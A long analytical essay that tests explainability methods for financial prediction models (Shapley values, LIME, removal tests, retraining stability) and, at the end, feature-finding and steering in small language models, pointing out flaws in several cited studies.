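Here d is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half.

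Take a baseline day with a return of 2 and average volume, on which the output is 0. If we restore the actual return first, the output stays at 0, so the return contributes nothing. If we restore volume first, the output rises to 0.005, and restoring the return then lifts it to 1.523, a contribution of 1.518. The return's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 1.518, or 0.759. Other baselines give quite different values:

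| Baseline day | Return's Shapley value | Volume's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 1.523 |
| a = 2, b = 0 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | 1.518 | 0 |

In each row, the values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline's output. But the return gets none of the credit in the first row, half in the second and all of it in the third. This is because each row compares today with a different baseline, such as an average day or an equally busy day with a strong rise.

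SHAP software usually averages over many baseline cases instead of using one. If half of them resembled the first row and half the second, the return would get 0.380 and volume 1.144. Averaging is sensible, but someone still has to choose the cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in absent inputs. The options include a fixed reference, random values within a range, values drawn from the data with or without regard to correlation, and cases that received a particular prediction.

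In lending, even the obvious choices of reference applicant can be awkward. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (2018) considered three for a network that predicts the probability that an applicant is high risk. The network gave the average applicant 59% and an applicant with no credit history 100%. An applicant on the decision boundary scored 50% by definition, but had no particular meaning to a lender. If a refused applicant scores 70%, attributions measured against the applicant with no history must add up to −30 percentage points. They would explain why the refused applicant's predicted risk was lower than the reference's, but the applicant wants to know why the lender refused.

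Comparing refused applicants with people who just passed avoids that problem, but there are still many people to choose from. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records, trained a tree-based model and explained each refusal by comparison with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 either at random or by how similarly the model's trees sorted them and the refused applicant. One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The contributions, in log odds of default, were:

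| | Random applicants who passed | Similar applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap, all inputs | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The randomly chosen applicants also used 53% of their credit on average, so credit use could not explain the gap. The similar applicants had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large, but the choice of comparison group changed the main reason in 32% of refusals. Errors in the fitted model mattered less. With the comparison group held fixed, the model and the true risk formula gave the same main reason for 93.2% of refused applicants.

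An explanation also depends on whether outputs are averaged as log odds or as probabilities. Suppose filling in an absent input gives log odds of default of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average log odds are 2, but averaging the probabilities and converting the result back to log odds gives 1.05.

### Cases that could not exist

Suppose an index has a high of 6,050 and a low of 5,980 one day, and daily highs and lows both average about 5,000 in the training data. A program that replaces only the high with its average creates a day whose high is about 980 points below its low. The network still computes an output for that day, but nothing in its training ensures that the output is sensible.

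The first table in this section has the same problem. When both inputs are 1, replacing the high with its average of 0 lowers the formula H from 1 to 0, leaves L at 1, and lowers 2H − L from 1 to −1. The three formulas nearly agree on real days, so their very different attributions come from nearly impossible days.

Credit records have similar constraints. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so the applicant above, with a limit of $30,809 and a balance of $16,229, was using 53%. If only the balance were replaced with the similar applicants' average of $8,089, the record would still show 53% use, but the new balance would be 26% of the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore replace all three numbers together. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) also recommends treating strongly correlated inputs as one, because replacing them separately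 can create records outside the range of the data, where the fitted model is unreliable.

However, grouping loses detail, such as whether a large contribution from revolving credit came from a balance that was too high or a limit that was too low. It also prevents impossible combinations only within a group, so an unlikely mix of one person's payment history and another's debts can still occur. Filling in values that usually accompany the known ones would avoid this, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that such values are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Filling in values this way can also give credit to an input that the model ignores, as the table of highs and lows showed.

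LIME has the same problem because it learns from altered copies of a case. According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), it makes each copy by keeping some inputs and replacing others, runs the model on the copies, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. The explanation will be poor if the copies don't represent the original model's behaviour near the case, and it can change with a different random set of copies.

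Even with realistic copies, an explanation can be wrong if the simple model cannot represent what the network does. The example network gives the same output for returns of 0.5 and −0.5. If LIME draws its copies evenly on both sides of a = 0, a straight-line fit will give the return a coefficient of zero, however many copies it uses.

### Values that depend on earlier values

Suppose a network receives yesterday's and today's prices but uses only today's to forecast tomorrow's. Yesterday's price helped to determine today's, so it is unclear whether an explanation should mention yesterday's price. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual methods, which give each input at each time a single score, cannot separate a direct effect from one that passes through a later value.

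The paper proposes its own definition of faithfulness, which compares two directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), or diagrams of arrows without loops. The first has an arrow from an input to the forecast if the input still carries information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. The second has an arrow for every input whose score in the explanation exceeds a threshold. The explanation is "DAG-faithful" if both graphs imply the same independence relations. The paper derives two conditions from this definition. An input must score zero if it adds no information about the forecast beyond what the other inputs provide, and two networks that agree on all the data that can occur must get the same scores.

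The paper then tests existing methods on three formulas, where x1 is yesterday's value, x2 is today's, and β, γ and δ are constants other than zero:

f1 = βx2

f2 = βx2 + γx1

f3 = βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1)

For f1 and f2, today's value is δ times yesterday's plus noise. For f3 there is no noise, so the part in brackets is always zero and f3 gives the same forecasts as f1. According to the paper, yesterday's value should therefore score zero under f1 and f3 and above zero under f2. The scores for yesterday's value include:

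| Method | f1 | f2 | f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime, a version of SHAP for time series | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| WinIT, which fills in realistic values | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ShapTime's score for f1 is a mistake on almost any definition, because f1 doesn't contain yesterday's value. WinIT makes the opposite mistake by missing the direct effect in f2. KernelSHAP gets both right, which contradicts the paper's proof sketch. According to the sketch, both versions of the Shapley value credit yesterday's value in a formula like f1, but only the version that uses correlation does. The other version gives it no credit, because it multiplies the value's distance from its mean by a weight of zero.

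Whether f3's score for yesterday's value should be above zero depends on how we define a faithful explanation. The formula contains yesterday's value, and raising that value by one unit while holding today's fixed changes the output by −γδ. If a faithful explanation describes how the model responds to any input, a score above zero is correct. It is wrong only if we ignore cases that cannot occur. Ignoring them may suit an investor who is confident that the relationship between the two days will last. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a faulty data feed sends an old price needs to know that f3 uses yesterday's value and f1 does not.

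The definition also has a problem in the paper's own example. When today's value is exactly δ times yesterday's, yesterday's value alone determines the forecast, so today's adds nothing either. Both inputs should then score zero, and the explanation would be empty even though the forecast varies from day to day. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the same effect with two identical records of a late payment. Neither record adds anything once the other is known, although the late payment is informative.

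It is also doubtful that the number of scores is the problem. The paper recommends a larger table, with an entry for each combination of input variable, forecast variable and time. But its examples have one variable and one forecast, so the larger table would have two entries, the same as the ordinary list. According to the paper's own abstract, the main fault lies in how methods compute the scores. Using one score per input does lose information when inputs interact. With a = 2 and b = 0 as the baseline, the example network's scores of 0.759 and 0.764 do not show that the return switches the effect of volume on and off. The larger table would not show this either, because it has no entries for pairs of inputs.

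### Approval from an expert

An analyst who expects recent prices to matter will probably accept a map that highlights recent days, even if the network did not rely on them. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses such expectations as a check. Its network predicts returns and trading from past returns and order flow (the balance of buying and selling). For Apple shares, the SHAP values indicated that net buying raised the predicted return and past gains lowered it. The researchers recognised these patterns as price impact and short-term reversal, and concluded that the network had learned financially sensible mechanisms.

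The match with known patterns is some evidence, because a network that had learned only noise would be unlikely to reproduce several of them at once. But if past gains had raised the forecast instead of lowering it, the researchers could have called the effect momentum, which is just as familiar. Since either result would have matched a known pattern, the match is little evidence of which one is right.

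People also tend to question explanations less when they agree with them. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which many data scientists trusted explanation tools too much, and warns that people who have spent a long time on a model more readily accept explanations that match their prior beliefs. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) gives a hypothetical hiring example. One explanation credits a candidate's predicted performance to a PhD, and another credits a rival's to an online course certificate. A manager who already values PhDs will feel surer of the first prediction and hire that candidate, although the explanation adds no evidence that the prediction is right.

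Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured this gap between confidence and accuracy in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the eight kinds of Shapley explanation they tested reliably improved reviewers' decisions, but several made reviewers more confident. The version that uses correlation raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% compared with no explanation. The version that replaces absent inputs with zero did best on a removal test, yet the odds that reviewers would call it clear were 43% below average. The models were logistic regressions and tree-based models, but reviewers saw only scores, charts and short reasons, so they would probably have reacted similarly to explanations of networks.

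An expert can miss a fault in a model when the explanation looks sensible. If a model predicts the closing price from information that was not available until after the close, someone who knows the market can spot the leaked data in a list of important inputs, but may also overlook it. Patel's study may contain such a leak. If the high and low come from the same day as the close, as the term "intraday price range" suggests, nobody could use the model to forecast, because traders don't know a day's final high and low until trading ends. The close would also have to lie between them, so it would be unsurprising that Patel's best models explained over 98% of the variation in closing prices. Yet the ranking of inputs looks sensible, and Patel read it as a finding about how markets set prices.

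The reply therefore holds when the expert checks the explanation against something that must be true, such as when each number became available or how credit use follows from balance and limit. The explanation must also be faithful enough to expose the fault, since it could attribute the prediction to a correlated input and hide the leaked one. The reply does not hold when the expert only asks whether the important inputs seem reasonable. Sarpong and Commey note that people can deliberately make attributions misleading while hardly changing the predictions, so an explanation can even look reasonable by design.

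Experts can also reject explanations that are correct. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the refused applicant had a credit history of more than 24 years, and its length counted against the applicant by 0.40 in the comparison with randomly chosen applicants. This explanation was correct because the simulation was built so that people who use much of their credit are less risky if their credit files are newer, and the model had learned that rule. Most loan officers would take the explanation for an error.

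## What happens when the explanations are tested?

Experts sometimes accept wrong explanations and reject correct ones, so a better check than their judgment is to rerun the network with some inputs replaced. If an input ranks high in the explanation, replacing it should change the output a lot.

### Four removal tests

Four removal tests are common. Each starts from an explanation's ranking of the inputs and a baseline value for every input:

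- **Deletion** replaces the inputs one at a time, highest-ranked first, and records how quickly the output moves away from its original value.
- **Insertion** starts with every input at its baseline, restores the actual values in the same order and records how quickly the output returns to the original.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the original output minus the output after replacing the k highest-ranked inputs. A high score is good.
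- **Sufficiency** is the original output minus the output when only the k highest-ranked inputs keep their actual values. A low score is good.

The example network has only two inputs, so a short table contains everything the tests need. On the day when a = 0.3 and b = 1, with averages as the baseline, the outputs are:

| Inputs at their actual values | Output |
|---|---|
| Return and volume | 1.302 |
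| Volume only | 1.523 |
| Return only | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |

An explanation that ranks volume first scores well on both measures. Replacing volume takes the output to 0, so comprehensiveness for k = 1 is 1.302. Keeping only volume gives an output of 1.523, slightly above the original, so sufficiency is −0.22. Ranking the return first swaps these scores, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.22 and a sufficiency of 1.302.

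The tests use only the ranking of the inputs, so they cannot detect the false explanation that the network predicts a rise because the stock has been climbing on heavy volume. Suppose an explanation gives volume a score of 1.0 and the return a score of +0.3. Relevance propagation correctly gave the return a negative score, but both explanations rank volume first. Someone who checks the table can find the mistake, because replacing the return raises the output.

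The tests can also give conflicting results. Suppose a fraud network outputs the larger of two warning signals, both equal to 1 for some payment, and an explanation includes only one of them. Replacing that signal leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, as if the signal were irrelevant. Keeping only that signal also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, which is a perfect score on that test. Both results are correct, because the signal is enough to cause the alert but isn't necessary for it.

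A good score therefore means that, for the replacements used, the output depends more on the highlighted inputs than on the inputs they were compared with, which are usually ranked at random.

### Better than random, on average

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, ran deletion and insertion tests on a network that forecasts grocery sales for the next 16 days. It uses the last 90 days of sales and promotions, and the same network serves 174,685 series, each for one product in one store. Kechyn drew 30 series at random and measured the gap between the curve from the explanation's ranking and the curve from a random order:

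| Test | Average gap | Standard deviation between series |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 |

Both average gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00003 and p = 0.003), and they changed little when Kechyn repeated the tests with five different samples of baseline cases. But the gap varied from series to series by about as much as its average in the deletion test, and by more in the insertion test. If the gaps followed a bell curve, the explanation's ranking would do worse than a random order for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn warns against concluding that the method explains every series equally well. A store manager cannot tell from the averages whether the explanation for a particular forecast is one of the bad ones.

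It is also unclear whether the tests support the explanation Kechyn recommends. That explanation divides each forecast among groups of inputs, such as recent trend and promotions, by revealing one group at a time in a fixed order and recording how the forecast changes. The tests rely on a ranking of individual inputs, which apparently came from SHAP, since the five repeats varied SHAP's baseline cases. Kechyn stresses that the group contributions add up exactly to the forecast. They would do so in any order, but the order can change each group's share, which is why Shapley values average over all orders.

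The procedure also works for market forecasts, since it only requires running the network, and the warning about averages still applies. The gaps would probably differ in size, because grocery sales follow a strong weekly cycle, which the network had partly learned, while daily returns have no pattern as strong. A good average over many series is also less useful to an investor, who usually cares about one index or a few stocks.

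### A ranking that ignores the network

Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, ran a removal test on exchange rates, among other data. They explained MOMENT, a general-purpose forecasting network, by ranking the last 128 time steps of its input. They then replaced the top-ranked steps with the average of the whole dataset. A forecast passed if it moved by more than a minimum amount and clearly more than it did when they replaced random or low-ranked steps. They also measured the average movement as they removed more and more steps:

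| Source of the ranking | Pass rate | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, from activations | 88.9% | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8% | 0.173 |
| TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences | 67.6% | 0.246 |
| NVExplain, with a simple local model | 59.9% | 0.183 |
| Random | 17.3% | 0.056 |
| Attention weights | 13.3% | 0.122 |

The two measures gave conflicting results for integrated gradients and TimeSHAP. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different times, did badly even though people often read them as explanations. Removing the time steps with the lowest attention changed the forecast more than removing those with the highest.

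NVExplain's own ranking came first on both measures, but its formula raises a problem. The method slides the input window forward one step at a time and measures how far the network's activations move. Leaving out the details for different forecast horizons, the score of the step j places back is a running total:

S(j) = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mⱼwⱼ

Here m is the size of each movement and w is a positive weight that shrinks with age. None of the terms can be negative, so the total cannot fall as j grows. Except for ties, the formula therefore ranks the steps in the same order for every input and every network. As printed, it would rank the oldest step first, but Li and colleagues' maps rank the most recent steps first. Their program presumably counts in the other direction.

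If the program otherwise follows the formula, the test replaced the most recent steps every time. Anyone could have written that ranking without running the network and got the same pass rate. A high pass rate is also unsurprising for exchange rates, because their latest values are often far from their long-run average, so replacing them creates a sudden jump just before the forecast.

MOMENT probably relies on recent values, so the ranking may be accurate. But the ranking would stay the same even if someone replaced all the network's weights, which is the fault that Adebayo and colleagues looked for in maps of photographs. Comparing the ranking with a "latest steps first" rule, as well as with a random ranking, would have revealed this fault.

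### Rebuilding the network as a formula

A ranking can pass a removal test with the wrong signs, or without using the network at all, because it only orders the inputs by importance. A formula is easier to test because it gives a number for every case. Suppose an analyst turns the story about a climbing stock into the formula a + b. On a day when a = 0.3 and b = 1, the formula gives 1.3, almost exactly the example network's output of 1.302. On a second day, when a = 2 and b = 1, it gives 3, while the network outputs 0.005. That one extra run refutes the story. It could not refute a heat map with volume in a strong colour and the return in a faint one, because the heat map doesn't predict an output for the second day.

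If a short formula reproduces a network's forecasts on cases that weren't used to write the formula, the explanation behind it accounts for the network's behavior on such cases. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* comes close to this check. Its network takes a stock's last 20 returns and last 20 signed volumes and predicts the next of each. A signed volume is positive if a buyer started the trade and negative if a seller did. The researchers trained the network on half of the June 2024 data for each of ten Nasdaq stocks and tested it on the other half.

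SHAP gave most of the credit to the latest return, r, and the latest signed volume, v. The researchers plotted these contributions and wrote a formula with the same shapes:

Next return = α + A tanh(βv) + sign(v) × [C − D tanh(λ|r|)]

Under the tanh(βv) term, buying pushes the next return up and selling pushes it down, with little extra effect from very large trades. If the last trade did not move the price, the part in brackets adds a push of C in the same direction. A price move in either direction weakens that push, and a move larger than arctanh(C/D)/λ reverses it. A second formula of the same form predicts signed volume. The two formulas together have 12 adjustable numbers, compared with 8,930 weights and thresholds in the network.

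The researchers also tried a longer version that includes 20 past trades, with effects that fade over time. Averaged over the ten stocks, each model predicted this share of the variance in the test data:

| Model | Next return | Next signed volume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 20 past trades | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Network, 20 past trades | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Formula, latest trade only | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Formula, 20 past trades | 8.5% | 9.9% |

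The formula that used only the latest trade predicted returns better than the linear model for all ten stocks and better than the network for seven. The network did better for Intel, Apple and Tesla.

This is good evidence that the SHAP values pointed to a real pattern in the market, but weaker evidence that they describe the network, because the researchers fitted the formula to market data rather than to the network's forecasts. Two forecasts can each predict 7% of the variance in returns and still be unrelated if they capture different parts of it. For Bank of America, the formula predicted 9.3% of the variance and the network 5.9%, so their forecasts must differ.

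The researchers compared the formula's average response curves with the network's and found similar shapes but differences in symmetry. The reversal after a large price move is weak evidence here because their fitting method keeps D larger than C, which guarantees a reversal at some size of move.

The researchers could easily check the formula directly by fitting it to the network's forecasts in the training half and measuring how much of the variation in the network's test-half forecasts it reproduces. A result near 100% would show that the formula describes the network well in ordinary trading. It would not show which of several correlated inputs the network uses, because formulas based on the day's high or low can give nearly the same forecasts on all real days.

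Simplifying a network can also make its explanations less likely to pass tests. Li and colleagues fitted a linear model around each forecast to make their explanations easier to read, and the pass rate on exchange rates fell from 88.9% to 59.9%. They suggest that the linear model could not approximate the network where it was strongly nonlinear.

### Stable explanations of fraud alerts

A fraud analyst would want similar payments to get similar explanations, and those explanations to stay stable after routine retraining. In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin (2026) measured both properties, along with faithfulness, on 590,540 online card payments with 445 inputs each. Uddin trained four models on the earliest 60% of payments, tuned them on the next 20% and tested them on the rest. The models were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM and a transformer, which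 are networks that read a card's recent payments in order; and a graph network, which links related payments.

Uddin explained 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate payments. For the fraudulent ones, "removed by top ten" in the table below is the share of the fraud score that disappeared after replacing the ten highest-ranked inputs. The other columns use these measures:

- **Accuracy** is average precision, for which guessing would score about 0.03.
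- **Retraining** compares the importance rankings of three models trained from different random starts, where 1 means identical rankings.
- **Noise** is the overlap between the top-ten lists before and after adding noise equal to 1% of each continuous input's standard deviation.

| Model | Accuracy | Removed by top ten | Retraining | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.503 | 56% | 0.907 | 0.654 |
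| LSTM | 0.353 | 38% | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Transformer | 0.385 | 40% | 0.858 | 0.993 |
| Graph network | 0.376 | 36% | 0.826 | 0.992 |

The LSTM had the most repeatable explanations, although it was the weakest predictor. XGBoost was the most accurate and had the most faithful explanations of fraud, but small amounts of noise changed about two of the ten inputs its explanations listed.

That instability may come from the model rather than the explanations. A decision tree compares each input with fixed cut-offs, so a tiny change in a payment can send it down a different branch and change the output sharply. A faithful explanation has to change too. Stability alone doesn't show that explanations are accurate, because a method that listed the same ten inputs for every payment would be perfectly stable but mostly wrong.

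Part of the difference may also come from the explanation methods. Uddin used a version of SHAP made for trees to explain XGBoost, and expected gradients to explain the networks. Expected gradients averages sensitivities over many points between the payment and randomly chosen other payments, which smooths out small changes. Uddin reported in an earlier version of the study that the LSTM's explanations were unstable, but withdrew that conclusion after changing the explanation method and the definition of stability.

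The removal test also shows that an analyst who sees only the top ten reasons misses nearly half of what produced an XGBoost fraud alert, and more than half for the other three models. The top ten were still clearly important, since replacing ten random inputs removed only about 2% of XGBoost's fraud score.

### Retraining a credit network

Retraining had a much larger effect in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff working paper by Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023). This group, which is not the one behind CLEAR-Trade, trained many networks to predict default among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, apparently using the same data as Horel and colleagues. The networks differed in size, training settings and random start.

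The latest repayment status was the most important input in Horel and colleagues' network. In the new study, it was the most important input in 34% of the better networks and the least important in another 34%. Sex was the most important in 9%. Logistic regression gave almost the same coefficients whichever fitting program the researchers used, as expected, since its error normally has a single lowest point that every program should find.

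Kumar and colleagues conclude that equally good networks can have very different explanations. They warn that a model builder could choose the network whose explanation is most likely to satisfy internal reviewers. The warning is sensible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the problem.

About 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that always predicts no default would be right about that often. The researchers counted any network with an accuracy above 78% as high-performing. Some of these networks may have learned very little, in which case the ranking of their inputs would be mostly noise.

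The two equal shares of 34% are also suspicious. An input's attributions are positive for some customers and negative for others, so their average is close to zero and can have either sign. If the researchers ranked the inputs by these signed averages, the repayment status could come first in one network and last in another despite having the largest effect in both. It would then be the dominant input in 68% of the networks, nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

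The researchers also scored how similar each pair of networks was in its predictions and in its explanations. Each scale runs from 0 for its least similar pair to 100 for its most similar, so scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other. The researchers nonetheless take the typical scores, 73.9 for predictions and 52.8 for explanations, to mean that the explanations varied more. Changing only the random start lowered the similarity of predictions by 8.3 points and that of explanations by 3.9.

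Other studies, including Wildi and Hadji Misheva's work with 100 Bitcoin networks, make the general conclusion more credible. The effect can also be small, as it was for Uddin's LSTM, at least when only the random start changes and there are 354,324 payments to learn from.

### When methods agree

Several explanation methods can miss the same effect in a network, so it is risky to take their agreement as a sign that the explanation is right, as many researchers do. In the example network at a = 0 and b = 1, sensitivity, relevance propagation, Levey's comparison with the average and the Shapley value with an average day as the baseline all give the return a score of 0. Yet a return of 0.5 or −0.5 would lower the output from 1.523 to 0.964, below the threshold of 1, and the network would no longer predict a rise. All four methods miss this effect because the return is already at its average.

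Freeborough and van Zyl (2022), in *Investigating Explainability Methods in Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Financial Time Series*, applied four methods to three networks that forecast the S&P 500's closing price seven days ahead. The networks were a simple recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a simplified LSTM. Each read the last 92 trading days of prices and volume. The methods were:

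- ablation, which replaces one value with the average of the values before it
- integrated gradients
- adding 1% noise to all the inputs for one day
- permutation, which replaces each value in a series with a randomly chosen earlier one

The three methods that compared days ranked the last few days as most important in every network. The three that compared series ranked volume as least important. Freeborough and van Zyl took these complementary results as support for the methods.

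The agreement is not fully independent, because ablation and integrated gradients used the same baseline, the average of the previous 91 values. A network that does little more than repeat the latest price would also produce these results. *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data* (Freeborough, 2022) reports average errors between 1.81% and 1.83% for the networks. If daily returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 1%, using today's price as the forecast for seven days ahead would give an average error of about 2.1%, so the networks may not have learned much more than to repeat the latest price.

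The LSTM and the GRU had almost equal errors but used the 92 days differently. The LSTM made little use of anything before day 78, while the GRU used most of the window and gave extra weight to the first few days. Freeborough and van Zyl suggest that the GRU had learned that the start of a financial quarter is especially informative. This cannot be right, because the window moves forward one day with each forecast, so its first day falls at a different point in the quarter each time. The window is also longer than a quarter, since 92 trading days span more than four months. The explanation would sound sensible to most investors, and none of the four methods could have corrected it, because they measure which inputs affect the output, not why.

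Valensky and Mohaghegh, in *Evaluating Transparency*, also worked with the S&P 500, applying SHAP, LIME and permutation to an LSTM, a convolutional network and a single decision tree. For the convolutional network, SHAP and LIME both indicated that the forecast relied on data from two and three days earlier and ignored the most recent day. Valensky and Mohaghegh wrote that this consistency "provides confidence in the model's behaviour", and suggested that slightly older data might be better for prediction.

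A simpler explanation is the network's design. Its first layer covers blocks of two days by two neighbouring series. The six series are open, high, low, close, adjusted close and volume, so they form five overlapping pairs. A pooling step then merges the pairs two at a time. With the usual default settings, the software drops the fifth pair, adjusted close and volume, because it has no partner. Volume is in no other pair, so it cannot affect the forecast. Nor can the most recent day if the window has an even number of days.

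The permutation scores fit this explanation well:

| Series | Pairs left after pooling | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 | 12.1% |
| High | 2 | 18.3% |
| Low | 2 | 29.6% |
| Close | 2 | 29.4% |
| Adjusted close | 1 | 10.5% |
| Volume | 0 | None |

If the researchers used the default settings, SHAP and LIME both correctly showed that the network ignored the latest day. But it did so because of how its layers fitted together, which has nothing to do with the S&P 500, so it was a mistake to read the explanations as a finding about the market.

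The methods gave different results for the decision tree. SHAP and LIME ranked the closing price first, while permutation gave the adjusted closing price 88.6% of the importance. The two columns normally contain the same numbers, because an index has no dividends or share splits of its own to adjust for, so an investor has no reason to care which one the tree used. A developer might care, and could have checked which methods were right by reading the tree, since each branch shows which column it tests.

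Agreement between the explanations of different models is not a reliable guide either. Uddin combined the LSTM and XGBoost, weighting them by how closely their attributions agreed for each payment. The combination scored 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for XGBoost alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When one fraud that XGBoost caught and one that it missed were paired at random, the caught one had the higher agreement 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if there were no connection. Uddin suggests that agreement mainly marks payments that are easy for both models.

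## Are explanations of language models used in finance more reliable?

When asked for its reasons, a language model can answer in fluent English, which none of the earlier networks could do. Finance researchers have used these models for explanation in three ways. They look for concepts in a model's activations, ask the model which inputs matter, or have it write up another model's attributions for a loan officer. All three are called explanations, but they go wrong in different ways and need different tests.

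### Finding a concept in the activations

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), both quantitative analysts at Barclays, looked for financial concepts inside small language models. The trade publication Risk.net ran a version of the work in September 2026 (Tatsat and Shater, 2026, *Beyond the black box*). A month later, the two analysts discussed the method as a way to monitor AI in a podcast by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

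A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every word. Single activations are hard to interpret because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list in a more readable form. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes:

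h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Dh

Here W and D are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h is much longer than x, and x′ is an attempt to rebuild x from it. Training minimises this quantity:

‖x − x′‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in h)

The squared term is the error in reconstructing x. The other term is a penalty for every active number in h, weighted by α, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with only a few active numbers. Researchers call each number in h a feature and hope that it stands for a single concept.

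Tatsat and Shater used ready-made autoencoders with 16,384 features for Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The features come without names. One way to label them is to have another language model read the passages in which a feature is most active and summarise what they have in common. The other is to strengthen the feature at the letter X while Gemma completes the sentence "The meaning of the word 'X' is". Gemma's completion for feature 471 described the credit or financial risk associated with an entity.

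Once the features are labeled, an analyst can see which ones become active. Tatsat and Shater calculated what share of the active features in a loan file related to bias. It was 41% for a note that called a single mother with irregular income a high risk, and 25% for a note about income and debt, so their program flagged only the first. But the features respond to language about bias, so if a decision depended on gender and the file's wording sounded neutral, the program would miss it.

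Another program searches official documents when two finance features make up less than 20% of the total activation, because a low share might mean the answer is invented. It searched for a question about the US securities regulator's Form 8-K, although the answer without the search already gave the main deadline of four business days. The program could also miss a false answer that is full of financial language.

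### Changing the concept

An active feature may have no effect on the output. In the example network, we can describe h1 and h2 by their average and their difference. The output is the difference, so the average doesn't affect it. The average is positive whenever the return is above its mean, so an analyst might label it "the stock has climbed". On the day when a = 0.3 and b = 1, this feature is active, at 0.271, and the network predicts a rise. Both observations fit the earlier false explanation about a climbing stock.

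Setting the average of the two activations to zero while keeping their difference changes them from 0.922 and −0.380 to 0.651 and −0.651. The output stays at 1.302, so the feature plays no part in the forecast. An intervention is stronger evidence than an observation because it separates a feature that affects the output from one that merely accompanies it. But the intervention doesn't show how the inputs matter, since the above-average return did lower the output by reducing the difference between the activations.

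In a language model, the equivalent step is to add a chosen amount, Δh, to one feature, rebuild the activations and let the model finish its calculation:

x̂ = D(h + Δh)

Tatsat and Shater call this steering. They tried it on sentences from financial news that people had sorted into five categories, from very positive to very negative, according to what the news meant for a company's financial health or its ability to repay debt. Gemma-2B classified the sentences as usual, then again with feature 471 strengthened:

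| Human label | Model's answer | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | Very positive | 654 | 953 |
| Very positive | Somewhat positive | 769 | 473 |
| Neutral | Somewhat positive | 132 | 36 |

The feature, or something tied to it, clearly affects the answers. It is less clear that the model now gives more weight to credit risk, as the researchers believe. All three changes would also occur if steering only made the model less likely to answer "somewhat positive". The researchers write that accuracy improved in every category, which counts against this, but they compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. Strengthening an unrelated feature by the same amount would have shown whether the improvement had anything to do with credit risk.

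Steering can also distort an answer. In a separate trial, the model gave a middling rating of 3 to a sentence about a company that had secured long-term financing and reduced its debt despite a drop in revenue. After the researchers strengthened a feature related to credit ratings and financial recovery, the rating rose to 4. The researchers said the new answer took into account a lower credit score, but the sentence does not mention a credit score.

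Another experiment used GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, and eight prompts about finance. Tatsat and Shater ran a correct and a corrupted version of each prompt, copied activations from the correct run into the corrupted one, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards the right answer. Copying activations from parts of layers 8 and 10 had the largest effect.

The only pair the researchers print in full has a flaw. The correct version is that if a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely "increase", and the corrupted version ends in "decrease" instead. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations are identical in both runs until the last word, and copying earlier activations between runs cannot change anything. If the researchers ran the pair as printed, they may have found the parts of the model that respond to the word "decrease", not the parts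 that predict stock prices. Changing "grows" to "shrinks" would have been a better test.

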